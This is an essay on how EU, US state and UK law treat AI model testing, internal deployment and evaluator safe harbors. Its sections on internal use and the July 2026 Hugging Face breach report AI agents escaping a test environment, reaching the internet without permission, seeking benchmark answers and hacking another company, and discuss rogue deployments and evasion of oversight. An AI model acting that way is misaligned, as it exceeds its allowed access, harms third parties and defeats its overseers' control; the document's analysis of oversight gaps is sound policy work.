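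According to LawAI, some authors have proposed that if a provider intends to put a model on the EU market, its duties apply as soon as development begins, but the regulator can't enforce them until the model launches. On this view, a provider that ignored the risks during training would be in breach once it launched the model, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Article 2(8) would still protect the provider from enforcement before launch, and permanently if the model never launched.

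In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that a model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main training that gives a model its general abilities. Any later development by the provider belongs to the same life cycle, whether it happens before or after the model reaches the market. The provider must assess systemic risk continuously throughout the life cycle, and can combine ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. An evaluation that a provider runs halfway through training is therefore part of what the Act requires, if the Act applies to the model.

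The claim about enforcement fits the guidelines less well. Providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, which could be many months before launch. The Commission says it may fine a provider for failing to notify, and does not make this conditional on launch. If it could not act until launch, the early deadline would be much less useful as a warning. Notification may be an exception to the proposed answer, or the answer may be too simple.

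The answer also depends on the provider's plans. The European Commission's Q&A page on the guidelines refers to notification of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". But a company may start training before deciding what to release, and it can change its mind. If it releases the model, the life cycle will include everything it did from the large training run onward. A cautious provider would therefore treat any model it might sell as covered from the beginning.

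The delay in enforcement may matter less in practice than in law, because the Commission's AI Office may learn about an evaluation before launch even if it can't yet demand one. The office expects to start talking with providers of systemic-risk models early in development. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those prove insufficient.

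The changes made in 2026 don't resolve these questions. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk rules but kept the wording of both research exclusions. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) also reports new guidelines on general-purpose models, which it dates April 28, 2026 in one place and July 18, 2026 in another. The thresholds and deadlines it describes match those of the July 2025 guidelines, so it is probably describing the same text. Those guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission uses the guidelines as the basis for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

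### The running example in Europe

Suppose the developer in the running example is American, has an office in Dublin, trains its model with more than 10^25 operations, and intends to sell it in Europe. The Commission should hear about the model around the time the training run begins, long before the outside evaluator gets access.

The developer then lends the model to the evaluator for three weeks. Evaluators often use an API, and the guidelines treat a model's first availability in the Union through an API as market placement, so on a very literal reading the loan could put the model on the market. Article 2(8) can't settle whether it does, because it protects testing only before market placement. The Blue Guide offers a better argument that the loan isn't market placement, because it treats lending a pre-production unit for testing as part of manufacturing, and the Commission wants its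 examples read in line with that guide. This argument works well for a model that the developer is still training, and less well for a finished model waiting for its launch date. If the evaluator is in the United States, the loan probably doesn't involve the Union market.

For the next two months, the developer uses the model internally, building it into a coding tool for its engineers, including those in Dublin. On a literal reading of the scope clause, the model is still not on the market. On Pistillo's reading, the developer puts the tool into service on the first day, and under Recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market from then on. The exception for internal processes probably doesn't help the developer, because code that goes into its products is arguably essential for providing those products. Under the Commission's older document, the exception wouldn't apply to a systemic-risk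 model in any case.

The choice between these readings matters less if the life-cycle view is correct. On either reading, the developer would then have to assess the model's risks throughout the loan and the internal use, because it plans to sell the model. But the Commission could enforce that duty two months earlier on Pistillo's reading.

Releasing the model to European customers counts as placing it on the market under any interpretation. The developer could avoid this by launching only outside the Union and clearly excluding use within it. If a customer then built the model into a product and sold it in Europe anyway, the Commission would regard the customer as the model's provider.

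### A model that the developer never plans to release

Suppose instead that the developer runs the same three-week test and then only ever uses the model internally. According to LawAI, OpenAI described one such model, which mainly drove the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, as "not intended for public release".

The life-cycle view explains why a model headed for the market must comply early, but this model isn't headed there. Whether the Act's model rules apply to it depends on whether internal use counts as market placement. If the Dublin engineers use the model in a coding tool and Pistillo is right about Recital 97, the developer must evaluate the model under the Act even though no customer will ever use it. If a court reads Article 2(1)(a) literally, the model rules don't apply. Even on the broader reading, the Commission might see little of the results. Kwon and Casper point out that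 the EU's voluntary Code of Practice ties its detailed reports on individual models to market placement, so for internal models regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures.

If the developer made its internal model by further training one that it already sells in Europe, the duty to keep assessing the model's risks would apply without relying on Recital 97. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the internal version would be part of a model already on the market. The duty would not apply on this basis if the developer started a new pre-training run for its internal model, although the new model might well be more dangerous.

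If the developer also kept the model away from its Dublin office, the model would probably fall outside the Act's rules for models, even on Pistillo's reading. Sending the model's work to Dublin might bring the system within the Act, because the output would be used in the Union. But Recital 97 applies only if the provider sells the system or puts it into service, and Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supply for use in the Union. A company could therefore run its most capable model entirely in California without owing the Commission an evaluation.

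## Models used inside the company that built them

A company that runs its best model only in California and never sells it may have no duties to the European Commission, but it must still report regularly to California on the model's risks. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act all define "deploy" to exclude a developer's own use, then place separate duties on that use. These duties are lighter than those for a release, and the public sees much less of the resulting information. Whether this lighter treatment makes sense depends partly on whether a model is still in development once its developer uses it for real work.

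### How the question arose

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized the usual focus on testing before public release. Unlike a car or a toy, a powerful model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company uses it. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research. METR still wanted developers to test before release, but also to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before "widespread internal usage".

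These dangers support different rules. Theft is possible as soon as the weights exist, even if no employee uses the model, so it calls for security duties that begin during training. Misuse and unintended aims depend much more on what the company lets the model do, so they are better reasons for a duty that begins with internal use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. It found that some definitions of "deploy" expressly included internal use, and that the word could usually cover more than public or commercial release "under specific interpretations", which a court need not adopt. California, New York and Illinois have since ruled out this broad reading in their own laws by requiring that deployment involve a third party.

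Stix and colleagues also expected the problem to grow. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company whose models can do some of their work gains an advantage and may prefer to keep those models to itself. Some models might then only ever be used inside the company, and a duty that begins at release would never apply to them. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal use at the time.

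### How far companies rely on internal models

More is known about how companies use AI internally than when Stix and colleagues cited Google, which was using it to write over a quarter of its new code. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put the share at Anthropic at about 90% and described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the first goal.

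These statements come from companies with products to sell, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how carefully people check it. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

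The companies could leave the exercise without public notice, and they could redact private information. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor very relevant. These limits seem more likely to have softened the findings than exaggerated them.

### The case for calling it deployment

Kwon and Casper consider a model internally deployed once it performs tasks and produces value within the company that built it. They treat development as the stage before a tool becomes operational. People talk about other equipment the same way. A boiler maker that heats its own factory with an unsold boiler is using the boiler, and an explosion would be just as dangerous to people nearby as if the boiler had been sold.

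The internal version of a model may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Customers usually get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and they reach it through a metered interface with content filters. Employees may have a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse. The company might let the internal model read private code, write experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite the model's standing instructions, so a malicious or careless employee could give it a harmful goal. An evaluation of the customer version would miss many of these risks.

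The case is stronger for models than for boilers because a model can help design its successors. A model that writes training code or analyzes experiments affects what its developer builds next, including models the public will use. Stix and colleagues worry in particular about a model that secretly pursues its own aims while doing AI research and gains access to more resources as the company comes to trust it.

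### The case against

Developers learn about a model by using it. If a company's support staff draft replies with a new model, the company gets both the replies and a record of the model's mistakes. Kwon and Casper want more oversight of internal use, but they accept that such use can be operation and testing at once, and that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

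Safety research could suffer too. A team that studies how to monitor a model has to run it, sometimes without its usual safeguards. If that run counted as deployment under the state laws, and no exception applied, the developer would have to publish a transparency report on a model it might never release. The exclusion for outside evaluators avoids the same problem. Thieves could also learn from the report that the model exists, and METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection.

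Internal deployment has no obvious start date, since employees may come to depend on a model gradually. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a model does important work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or operates with reduced safeguards. These criteria would cover a coding agent that can change production software, whatever the company calls the project. But the last criterion might also cover research on monitoring, and regulators would depend on the company to report the facts.

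The alternative is to limit the total computing power a company uses to run a model. This would be harder to game, but it would be a poor measure of risk. A harmless tool that every employee uses constantly might exceed the limit long before a dangerous one that only a few people use.

The arguments for treating internal use as deployment are convincing reasons to assess a model before employees depend on it, but much weaker reasons to apply every release duty, particularly publication, on the same day. A law can require the early assessment without calling internal use "deployment", and the three states have partly done this.

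### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. They found that internal use could escape oversight under all of them because their scope is unclear, assessments happen at fixed points, and regulators know too little.

In the EU, there is a dispute over whether a company's own use of its model brings that model within the AI Act. The California and New York laws clearly address internal use, but some of their duties depend on whether the use is "extensive", which neither law defines.

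Assessment at fixed points works for a product that stays the same between versions. Customers dislike sudden changes to a released model, but a company can alter an internal model every day. It can also copy the model and adapt each copy for a different job. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and modifies it daily throughout February. By March, the system's abilities may be quite different.

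Here is how the example might go, with some details invented. In January, the model can read the company's code and suggest changes, and an engineer approves each one. The assessment finds little risk, mainly because the model can't act alone. In February, the company fine-tunes the model on its private code, then lets it run tests, make small changes without approval and, later, start short training runs overnight. Each step saves a little time and seems minor compared with what the model could already do. By March, the model can change the code that trains its successor while the engineers are asleep, so the January assessment no longer describes the model in use.

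SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so at the end of March the developer can send California a summary of its January assessment. Presenting those findings as current might violate the ban on misleading statements, and the developer would have to carry out a new assessment if its own framework requires one. But the statute itself doesn't require a new assessment after a given number of changes.

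Kwon and Casper blame this partly on the developer's freedom to decide when a modified model needs new disclosures. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive suggests that the gap is wider. A developer must publish these disclosures, called transparency reports, only when it deploys a model, so no change to a purely internal model would trigger one, however large the change. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering February's events because it lists new tools and more computing power at run time among the reasons to update a model's report, but the provider still judges whether the change is material.

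The shortage of information makes the other two gaps harder to fix. Users complain about released models, researchers test them and the press covers them, but none of this happens with an internal model. To show that a law applies, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into a model and how the company uses the model. But it may have no right to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. The proposed federal bill, which counts a model as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody, would let officials request code and weights, but they would first need to know which developer to ask.

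In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. Illinois, whose law came after Kwon and Casper's paper, will require a similar statement from January 1, 2027, with annual renewal. California has no such register. Officials can use the statements to see which companies to watch, but companies don't have to list their internal models or what those models can do.

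### The separate duties in the state laws

All three states require a large developer's framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment connects this provision with growing concern about models that evade the controls placed on them. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

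California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these matters. The New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves a little less room for generalities. None of the laws sets a level of risk at which internal use must stop. The developer writes its own rules and must follow them. In New York, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

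"Extensively" could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the hours they spend with it, or how much the company depends on the results. The choice matters because the amount of use is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose 5,000 employees use a model to search the staff handbook, while two engineers let another model start training runs. The handbook model is used more extensively on any ordinary reading, but the engineers' model needs the review more. A careful developer would define the word in its framework by what a model is permitted to do as well as how much it is used, but a less careful developer could choose a definition that postpones the review for months.

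In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set that other schedule itself and notify the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to the schedule. The Illinois text also mentions the agency's agreement, but it is awkwardly worded, and the agreement might apply only to later updates.

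The phrase "any assessment" leaves another gap, because a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. The framework duty partly closes this gap, because a company that publishes a procedure for assessing internal risk has to follow it and will then have assessments to summarize and send. How often it makes them still depends largely on what it promised.

The Illinois General Assembly's text doesn't require the framework until 2028 but sets no such delay for the summaries. A developer might therefore have to report its assessments to the state for a year before it has to publish how it makes them.

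### Who can read the summaries

California already accepts these summaries through a confidential portal, linked from the state emergency office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office, Cal OES, must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain one by filing a request. Illinois exempts them from its Freedom of Information Act.

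New York clearly meant to do the same, but its cross-reference appears to be wrong. The exemption covers reports on internal use under section 1421, whereas the duty to send them is in section 1422. In SB 53, the duty is in the section on transparency, so the drafters probably moved it and forgot to update the reference. Someone could use the mistake to argue that the exemption doesn't cover these reports. A court would more likely read the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, because otherwise it would apply to almost nothing.

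New York also expressly lets its office pass the summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. The California and Illinois laws authorize officials to forward safety incident reports, but those provisions don't mention the summaries.

California lawmakers chose to keep these assessments secret when they dropped the July 2025 bill's requirement to publish them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among those made to address opponents' concerns. Opponents had a reasonable point about trade secrets and security, but the July version already allowed redactions for both.

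A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a model. If it only uses the model internally, the summary goes to the state, where it is exempt from public disclosure. That exemption applies to the government's records and does not stop the developer from publishing the same information itself.

If a developer later releases a model, it might have to publish a summary of the risk assessments it made while only its employees had the model. The transparency report must summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" that the developer made under its framework, and the framework has to cover internal use. Read literally, this includes the earlier assessments. A developer could reply that lawmakers deliberately took internal assessments out of the public reports, and the committee's account supports that reply. The literal reading seems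 slightly better because the enacted text makes no exception for internal assessments, but a developer that left them out would have a respectable defense.

The developer in the running example uses its model internally for two months before release. Suppose it sends California a summary in the week before internal use begins. The next summary isn't due for three months, so customers could have the model about a month before the state receives an assessment of how employees used it. If the developer instead cancels the release and keeps using the model internally, the state will still get the next summary on schedule.

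## When the law treats testing as a category of its own

California, New York and Illinois exclude evaluation access from their definitions of "deploy" and leave the terms of the test to the developer and the evaluator. A law can go further by permitting a test that would otherwise be illegal, setting conditions for it, and protecting the people who run it. The EU does this for some tests that affect the public, and the United Kingdom has begun to do it for tests that might produce child sexual abuse images.

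### Real-world testing in the EU

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts most testing before launch, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

Suppose a company has built a system that ranks job applicants and wants to try it on real applicants at an employer in Lyon. A test on old applications in the company's own laboratory falls within the exclusion and hurts nobody, but a bad ranking in the Lyon trial could keep someone from getting a job. The trial also looks much like putting the system into service, which happens at "the moment of first use within the Union by the end user", according to the Blue Guide, quoted in Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). Without a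 special rule, the company might have to meet every requirement for a high-risk system before it could collect the data showing whether it had met them.

Under the Act, a real-world test doesn't count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service as long as the company meets all the conditions in Article 60, or those of a regulatory sandbox, a program in which an authority supervises work on new systems. A company that fails to meet a condition loses this protection and may have put an unfinished high-risk system into service.

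As adopted in 2024, Article 60 covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. The company must send a testing plan to the national authority that polices the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The applicants in Lyon must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The employer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's rankings. The test can last six months and may be extended for up to six more. During that time, the authority can inspect without warning, and the company must report serious incidents and remains liable for damage.

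The public learns very little about these tests. The company must register the test in an EU database, but under Article 71 only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. The company must also report the test's results to the authority, but it need not publish them.

These rules rarely help with evaluating a frontier model. They apply to systems rather than models, and they are designed for tests of a system's intended purpose. An evaluator who checks whether a model will help with biological weapons is testing a use that the developer forbids. The rules also offer no obvious route for a public trial of an ordinary chatbot, because Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. Giving the chatbot to a thousand European users probably counts as placing it on the market. Even for hiring tools, the special status has little effect until December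 2, 2027, when the duties it postpones begin.

### Britain's authorized testers

In Britain, testing whether an AI model will produce indecent images of children can be a crime, because making or possessing such an image is illegal even if a model generated it. If the model produces one, the tester may have committed an offense, so the tester's legal risk grows with the severity of the fault found. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from this testing or facing significant legal risk. As a result, they can't verify that their safeguards work.

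Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense. The defense can cover anything they do in testing whether a technology could create prohibited material, or in investigating whether someone made or adapted the technology for that purpose. An earlier version of the bill dealt only with generators of child abuse images, but the enacted list of offenses also includes extreme pornography and some intimate images of adults.

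The list includes a new offense of possessing a generator of child abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison. The offense had not come into force by August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet, says that the offense targets people who optimize models to create abuse images, not ordinary AI developers. But a charity studying one of those models would have to possess it, so it would need the defense too.

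The statutory definition of testing is not limited to unreleased models, although the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the measure as a way to assess models before their release. An authorized tester could examine a partly trained model, a finished one awaiting release, or one that anyone can download, and the defense would not depend on whether the test counted as development or deployment.

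So far, the act only gives ministers the power to create the defense. It became law on April 29, 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection page, and sections 111 and 112 came into force two months later. Nobody can rely on the defense until ministers make the regulations and authorize a tester, and they don't appear to have made any regulations yet. A developer that started testing because of the government's announcement would face the same legal risk as before.

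The act doesn't restrict who can become an authorized tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to remove them. The Home Office memorandum adds that the minister could authorize staff in a government department, which would presumably allow the UK AI Security Institute to take part. The act would also let an independent researcher apply, but they might struggle to pay the fees or meet the security conditions.

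Those conditions are mostly unknown. The regulations can set them or leave them to the minister, and can let the minister suspend or withdraw an authorization. They can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and to protect researchers' wellbeing. In the House of Lords, the minister Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Section 111 allows the regulations to include conditions but doesn't require them to, so that promise depends on what ministers write. Parliament must approve the regulations but not each authorization, and section 111 doesn't require anyone to publish the testers' names or findings.

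Authorization also doesn't give testers access to a model. A charity would still need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, and a developer that preferred not to know could choose not to test. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* welcomes the measure but objects that it permits testing without requiring it, and calls for a separate AI bill with mandatory assessment before release. This is a fair criticism of how far the measure goes, but Parliament could hardly require a test that exposed the tester to prosecution, so it had to create the defense first or at the same time.

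### Drug trials and driverless cars

Suppose a company wants to test an unapproved heart drug on 200 American patients. Federal law generally bars shipping the drug across state lines before approval, but exempts shipments for a clinical investigation. The company sends the Food and Drug Administration its trial plan and its laboratory and animal results, and can start after 30 days unless the agency stops it. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the patients must consent. The doctors report serious harms to the company, which must tell the agency within seven days of learning about an unexpected death that the drug may have caused. For most trials after the earliest phase, the company must enter the trial in a public register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must usually post the results within a year of collecting the main data, though it can delay this while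 it seeks approval. The agency's file stays largely confidential, but the public can learn that the trial exists before anyone knows the outcome, which makes a bad result harder to hide.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them with nobody at the wheel, and deploying them. A company whose engineers ride around San Francisco in its prototypes needs a testing permit. To sell rides, it needs a deployment permit and permission from the state's utilities commission. The department's definition of deployment covers use by the public and commercial service outside a testing program, so it resembles the definition of "deploy" in SB 53. But testing also has its own reporting rules. Under rules from 2018, companies had to report collisions during testing within ten days. They also had to file yearly figures on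 disengagements, when the software failed or the safety driver took over, and the department published both. Companies didn't have to file disengagement figures for deployed cars, so in this respect Californians could learn more about cars being tested than about cars already carrying paying passengers. In 2025, the department proposed replacing these figures with reports on a wider range of failures.

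### After release, an evaluator is a customer

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, including people the developer would not have invited, but the law generally gives these evaluators no special status. They agree to the same terms of service as other customers. Those terms commonly forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards, even though a serious test of the safeguards consists of such attempts. The developer can close an evaluator's account and could sue for breach of contract.

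Computer-misuse law adds a more serious but less certain risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to use a database don't exceed their access just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a chatbot's terms is therefore probably not a federal crime in itself. An evaluator who opens a second account after the developer has closed the first faces a greater risk, because the developer has clearly withdrawn permission.

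In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that act. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so someone testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm might not qualify. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as passed, has no defense for research.

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids most of these problems. There is no account to close and no company computer to access, though the model's license may still restrict its use.

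### The safe harbor proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws. Such research includes red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper also asks for a "technical safe harbor", a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for the same work. The second promise matters more from day to day, because a company can close an account in seconds and rarely needs to sue.

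The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 comes closest to adopting what Longpre and colleagues proposed. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access to released models. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. But the promise protects only evaluators whom the developer has already accepted, so it doesn't seem to cover a graduate student who breaks a chatbot's safeguards from a personal account.

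American law has changed less. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused researchers an exemption from the copyright rules against bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that much of what deterred them, such as account suspensions, came from AI companies' policies rather than those rules. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 without the safe harbor for evaluators that Bommasani and colleagues had supported that June. HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only where a company adopts it.

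The main objection to a safe harbor is that it could protect bad actors. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent can claim to be testing whether the model provides them, and their prompts may be identical to a real evaluator's. This objection is fairly weak against the promise not to sue, because the promise covers only good-faith work, a court can examine the person's conduct afterwards, and a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors.

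The objection is much stronger against the promise to keep accounts open. The company has to decide while the prompts are arriving, and if it wrongly trusts a user, it can't take back the instructions once it discovers the bad faith. Longpre and colleagues suggested that an independent body could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal against suspensions. Advance approval seems necessary for weapons tests, where one successful answer could do great harm. It would be excessive for a test of political bias, where an appeal should be enough. Approval also favors people with a university or a company behind them, although outsiders without either most need protection.

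### What could carry over to frontier models

Regulators require permission for drug trials and road tests because the test itself puts people in danger. Questioning a model on a closed server endangers almost nobody, and a 30-day wait for approval would outlast the three-week loan in the running example. A cybersecurity test that could reach the internet is more like testing a car on a public road, as the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. Requiring a permit for such tests would make sense, with containment as the main condition. Consent could not serve as a safeguard the way it does in medicine, because testers cannot know in advance which company's servers a model might break into, so they cannot ask that company first.

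The EU's time limit would be easy to add to the state laws. Their exclusion for evaluation never expires, so a developer could call a customer preview an evaluation for as long as that was plausible. This would be harder if the exclusion lapsed after six months unless the developer explained why the test needed longer.

A criminal defense like Britain's is useful only where the test's output is itself illegal. Written instructions for an attack are a partial example. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but it already has a defense of reasonable excuse, which can cover academic research. An evaluator would be safer with advance authorization than with a defense to raise after being charged. Ministers can add offenses to the list in section 112, but the Home Office justified that power by citing changes in the law on prohibited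 images, so using it for weapons would stretch its purpose.

A special status for testing could protect an evaluator of a frontier model from prosecution or a lawsuit and still leave the developer free to refuse access to the model. In the drug, car and EU schemes, the maker normally applies to test its own product, and the regulator decides whether the test may go ahead. These schemes give outsiders no right to run a test.

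A testing category could keep public registration but delay publication. An entry that named an unreleased model on the first day of testing would alert competitors, which is one reason for excluding evaluations from "deploy". A developer could file a sealed entry with the state when the three-week loan begins, giving the evaluator's name, the risks under test and the length of access, and the state could publish it six months later. If the developer canceled the release and kept the model for its own engineers, the public would still learn that the test took place and could ask about the results.

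## When a model causes harm during a test

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the models being tested escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had no part in the test. Duties that begin at release are little help in a case like this. Some laws instead require developers to report certain harms, but they differ on which models they cover and how severe the harm must be.

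### The breach of Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in training. In May and June, agents (models that take actions on a computer) found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't realize how much it mattered, and OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests.

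The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Some agents that got stuck searched for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. From July 10 they worked their way into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

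Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

Two models took part. Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, repeated one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. DW reported that GPT-5.6 launched in July, apparently on July 9. That would be after the tests had restarted and a day before the agents first obtained Hugging Face credentials.

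OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had made both models less likely to refuse so that it could measure their full hacking ability. It had also not monitored the agents' reasoning during the test, although it did so for most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI later estimated that its current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test therefore had less protection than much of the company's ordinary internal work, even though the models in it were trying to hack things.

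### Whether EU law covered these models

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident probably didn't have to be reported. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so in his view Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which excludes testing before launch, applies. He also argues that the reporting duty covers only models already on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, disagrees about this incident but warns that future ones may not be reportable.

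Küsters' argument works better for Internal Model 1 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that Sol is a released product available in Europe. The exclusion ends at launch, so if the July 9 date is right, it no longer applied to Sol when the agents entered Hugging Face. The tested version of Sol had fewer safeguards than the one customers use, but the Commission would still treat both as the same model.

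OpenAI could reply that Sol played a minor part and that the company had to tell the AI Office only about that part. This seems too narrow, because Article 55 asks for "relevant information" about a serious incident, and nobody could understand Sol's copying of data without knowing what the other agents were doing.

If OpenAI had launched Sol two weeks later, the case would have depended on Internal Model 1 alone, and therefore on whether a company can place a model on the market by using it internally. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that this could include the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. It said it would judge each incident separately. This position goes even further than Pistillo's reading, which leaves work done before any deployment outside the Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the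 European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty".

The Act might also apply because Article 2(8) doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were operating in the real world by July 11. But that term covers trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI never planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. He may be right about what the law should do, but the definition of real-world testing does little to support his position.

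### Whether the breach was a "serious incident"

Even for a model the Act covers, the provider has to report only serious incidents. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines one as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
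- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the company contained it, so any disruption was probably reversible, even if a site that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure. Harm to property is more plausible, since the agents took private code and left Hugging Face with a large clean-up, but the Act doesn't define "serious". The agents also obtained some private data. If that included personal data about Europeans, someone may have breached data protection duties, which protect a fundamental right. This case supports the wide industry criticism, reported by DLA Piper, that these terms are vague.

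The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, makes the question much easier. Under Commitment 9, signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The breach of Hugging Face fits that description well. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, so a first report would have been due by July 25.

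The Code is voluntary and can't add a category to the statute, so a provider that hadn't signed could still argue from Article 3(49) alone. Reporting is less risky for a signatory than it might seem, because under the Code a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

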